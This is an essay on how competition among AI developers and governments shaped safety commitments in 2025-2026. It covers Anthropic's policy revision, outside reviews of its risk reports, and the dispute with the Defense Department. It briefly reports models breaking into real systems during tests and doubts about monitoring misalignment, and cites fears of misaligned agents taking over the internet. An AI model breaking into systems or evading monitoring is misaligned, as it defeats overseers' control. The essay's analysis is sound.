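Lost output explains little of the change so far. Anthropic says it met its existing standard at reasonable cost, although it had expected the standard's security requirements alone to occupy 5% to 10% of its employees. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research center on AI governance, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company withdrew a promise about more expensive safeguards. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen.

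The revision relies on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already impose. If five developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14.1%. If one of them stops, the risk falls only to 11.5%. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points, but if all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 14.1%.

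Anthropic's case is stronger if its presence makes the other developers safer. If each of the four remaining developers would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe without Anthropic's research and example, their combined chance after it left would be 15.1%, slightly worse than before. The argument then depends on how much Anthropic improves its rivals' behavior, which it has an incentive to overestimate.

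The policy makes this argument harder to use. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument to proceed when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The decision then needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, as well as two executives.

GovAI reacted rather negatively at first and worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, but he prefers an open retreat to quietly breaking the promise later. Other critics said that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. The 2024 footnote shows that the policy was already conditional, though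 readers could easily have missed the footnote.

Anthropic's admission of competitive pressure is fairly credible because it damages the company's reputation for caution, though it also helps the company by shifting some of the blame to rivals. The documents show that Anthropic expected competition to make the old promise too burdensome. Even without competitors, it might not have kept the promise, because some of the required security might have been out of reach.

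Smaller revisions are even harder to interpret. In May 2025, the month it first had to apply its stronger standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the relevant danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. The timing suggests that the old requirement was difficult to meet, but Anthropic's technical explanation may also be correct.

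### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

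The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

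If this assessment is right, the present safety record is weak evidence of whether developers will pay for adequate control. Models' limited ability now provides protection at no expense to developers, but that protection disappears as models improve. Developers will then have to rely more on safeguards, probably at greater expense, and a developer that has never relied on them may not know how well they work.

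METR's evaluators got much closer access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On July 8 Anthropic had revised its definition of automated research to exclude steady progress, even if that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which it admits is difficult to define.

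Rivalry limited what the public learned from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead and may also slow a dangerous race, and it is unclear from them which aim mattered more. They also make the conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

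Developers can also depart from their rules without changing them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for 11 months of work by contractors, covering 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Readers who only compared policy texts would have missed both lapses. They came to light because the revision that weakened Anthropic's promise to pause also introduced regular risk reports, in which the company has promised to include noteworthy departures from its stated practice.

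### Restricted releases and added safeguards

Developers have also held back products they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of safety decisions that cost the company business. The list includes the Mythos delay, strict filters on biology and support for state regulation.

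Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. For example, a company short of computing power loses less by limiting access to an expensive model. Anthropic later sold the same kind of model more widely with stronger safeguards. A developer that is unwilling to sell a dangerous model without safeguards can serve more customers when its safeguards improve.

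A developer that restricts a model's release can also keep most of the competitive benefit. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had not released by August. An unreleased model earns no revenue from customers, but its developer may be able to use it to build the next one.

New evidence best explains the safeguards that followed the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within about a month of disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI had paused training after its own, more serious incident. Both companies tightened control when they had a concrete failure to explain to customers and governments, without waiting for a rival to go first.

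Amodei cited the OpenAI incident in September when he called for slower progress across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with a similar degree of misalignment could take over the entire internet.

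Anthropic committed on its own to only one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on the pace of development would come through coordination among companies and governments, which Amodei writes would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that expects to lose business by slowing down alone would make the same choice. It would immediately accept a control that loses it little business, but accept one that loses it more only if its rivals do too.

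Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common slowdown could protect its lead. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, also responded favorably to the plan, which they had little reason to do if it only protected Anthropic. They can praise the plan without accepting any restriction, however, until someone proposes a specific limit.

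Competition can sometimes strengthen safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, but his account fits the spread of safety frameworks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months of Anthropic's.

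Amodei thinks Anthropic can best exert this influence by leading the field, and concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The argument is difficult to test and could justify almost any concession that keeps Anthropic ahead. Amodei drew up his list of costly decisions in reply to criticisms published by Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode. Calvin's criticisms include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its withdrawal of the promise to pause. Amodei calls the spending ordinary business and defends withdrawing the promise as necessary flexibility. He agrees that Anthropic handled some of the other matters Calvin raised badly.

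### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The department had a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that attack without human involvement.

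The department said that it had no plans for either use but that a contractor should not dictate terms to the military. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. If both sides were sincere, the limits prevented nothing the department intended to do, so the dispute was about who had the authority to decide and had little to do with lost output.

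On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, which also threatened its sales to defense contractors. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After public criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later. Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's terms.

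A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. By September Anthropic was back at the White House with its competitors, and in October Amodei listed the clash among the decisions that had cost the company business.

This is the clearest case in which a rival gained a customer after a developer refused to loosen a restriction. But the customer was a government that could punish the developer in ways no ordinary buyer can, so politics explains more of the pressure than competition does. Other customers rewarded the refusal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

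Trump's order came three days after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Despite the timing, the company was probably not yielding to the government, since rewriting a whole policy takes much longer than a few days and Anthropic made no concession on the two limits the department cared about.

### Governments and competitiveness

Governments have been more open than companies about loosening rules to compete. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order that replaced it was titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence."

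The administration later asked for more control, but on voluntary terms. On September 29, 2026, six companies joined a White House accord on "super intelligence." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

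A voluntary accord leaves each company free to do less if a rival does less. It may still make later rules easier to write, because the companies have already agreed to the principle. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The European Union postponed rules that were already law. Its AI Act sets special requirements, including effective human oversight, for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed these requirements by 16 months for some systems, to December 2, 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2, 2028. The first group had been due to comply on August 2, 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

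Competitiveness was central to the official case for the amendment. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules, which it said could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package followed a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. More than 40 large European companies had also asked for a two-year pause.

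The Commission also wanted a delay because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Enforcing the duties on time would have imposed costs on companies before they knew what counted as compliance. The missing standards justified a delay but not a permanent exemption, and the amendment kept the duties in law. If Europe postpones the duties again after the standards are ready, concern about competitiveness will be the more likely explanation.

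The same amendment bars companies from offering AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces that the ban has applied since December 2. Legislators added it to the original proposal after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced such images in large numbers. The victims were outsiders whom the market did not protect, and few European businesses stood to lose revenue from the ban. Pressure to compete did not prevent a new rule in a case where the harm was obvious and the lost output was small.

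### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let a superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such decisions, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

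Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguishes an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs society, and says that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its report.

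None of the companies changed a product or policy in this exchange, so it is weak evidence about what they will do. It does suggest that they expect the public to prefer the developer that promises to keep people in control, which gives them a commercial reason to make that promise. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car or medical decision, but it becomes harder to apply if companies and governments hand over one task after another, each for a good reason, until people make few of the important decisions.
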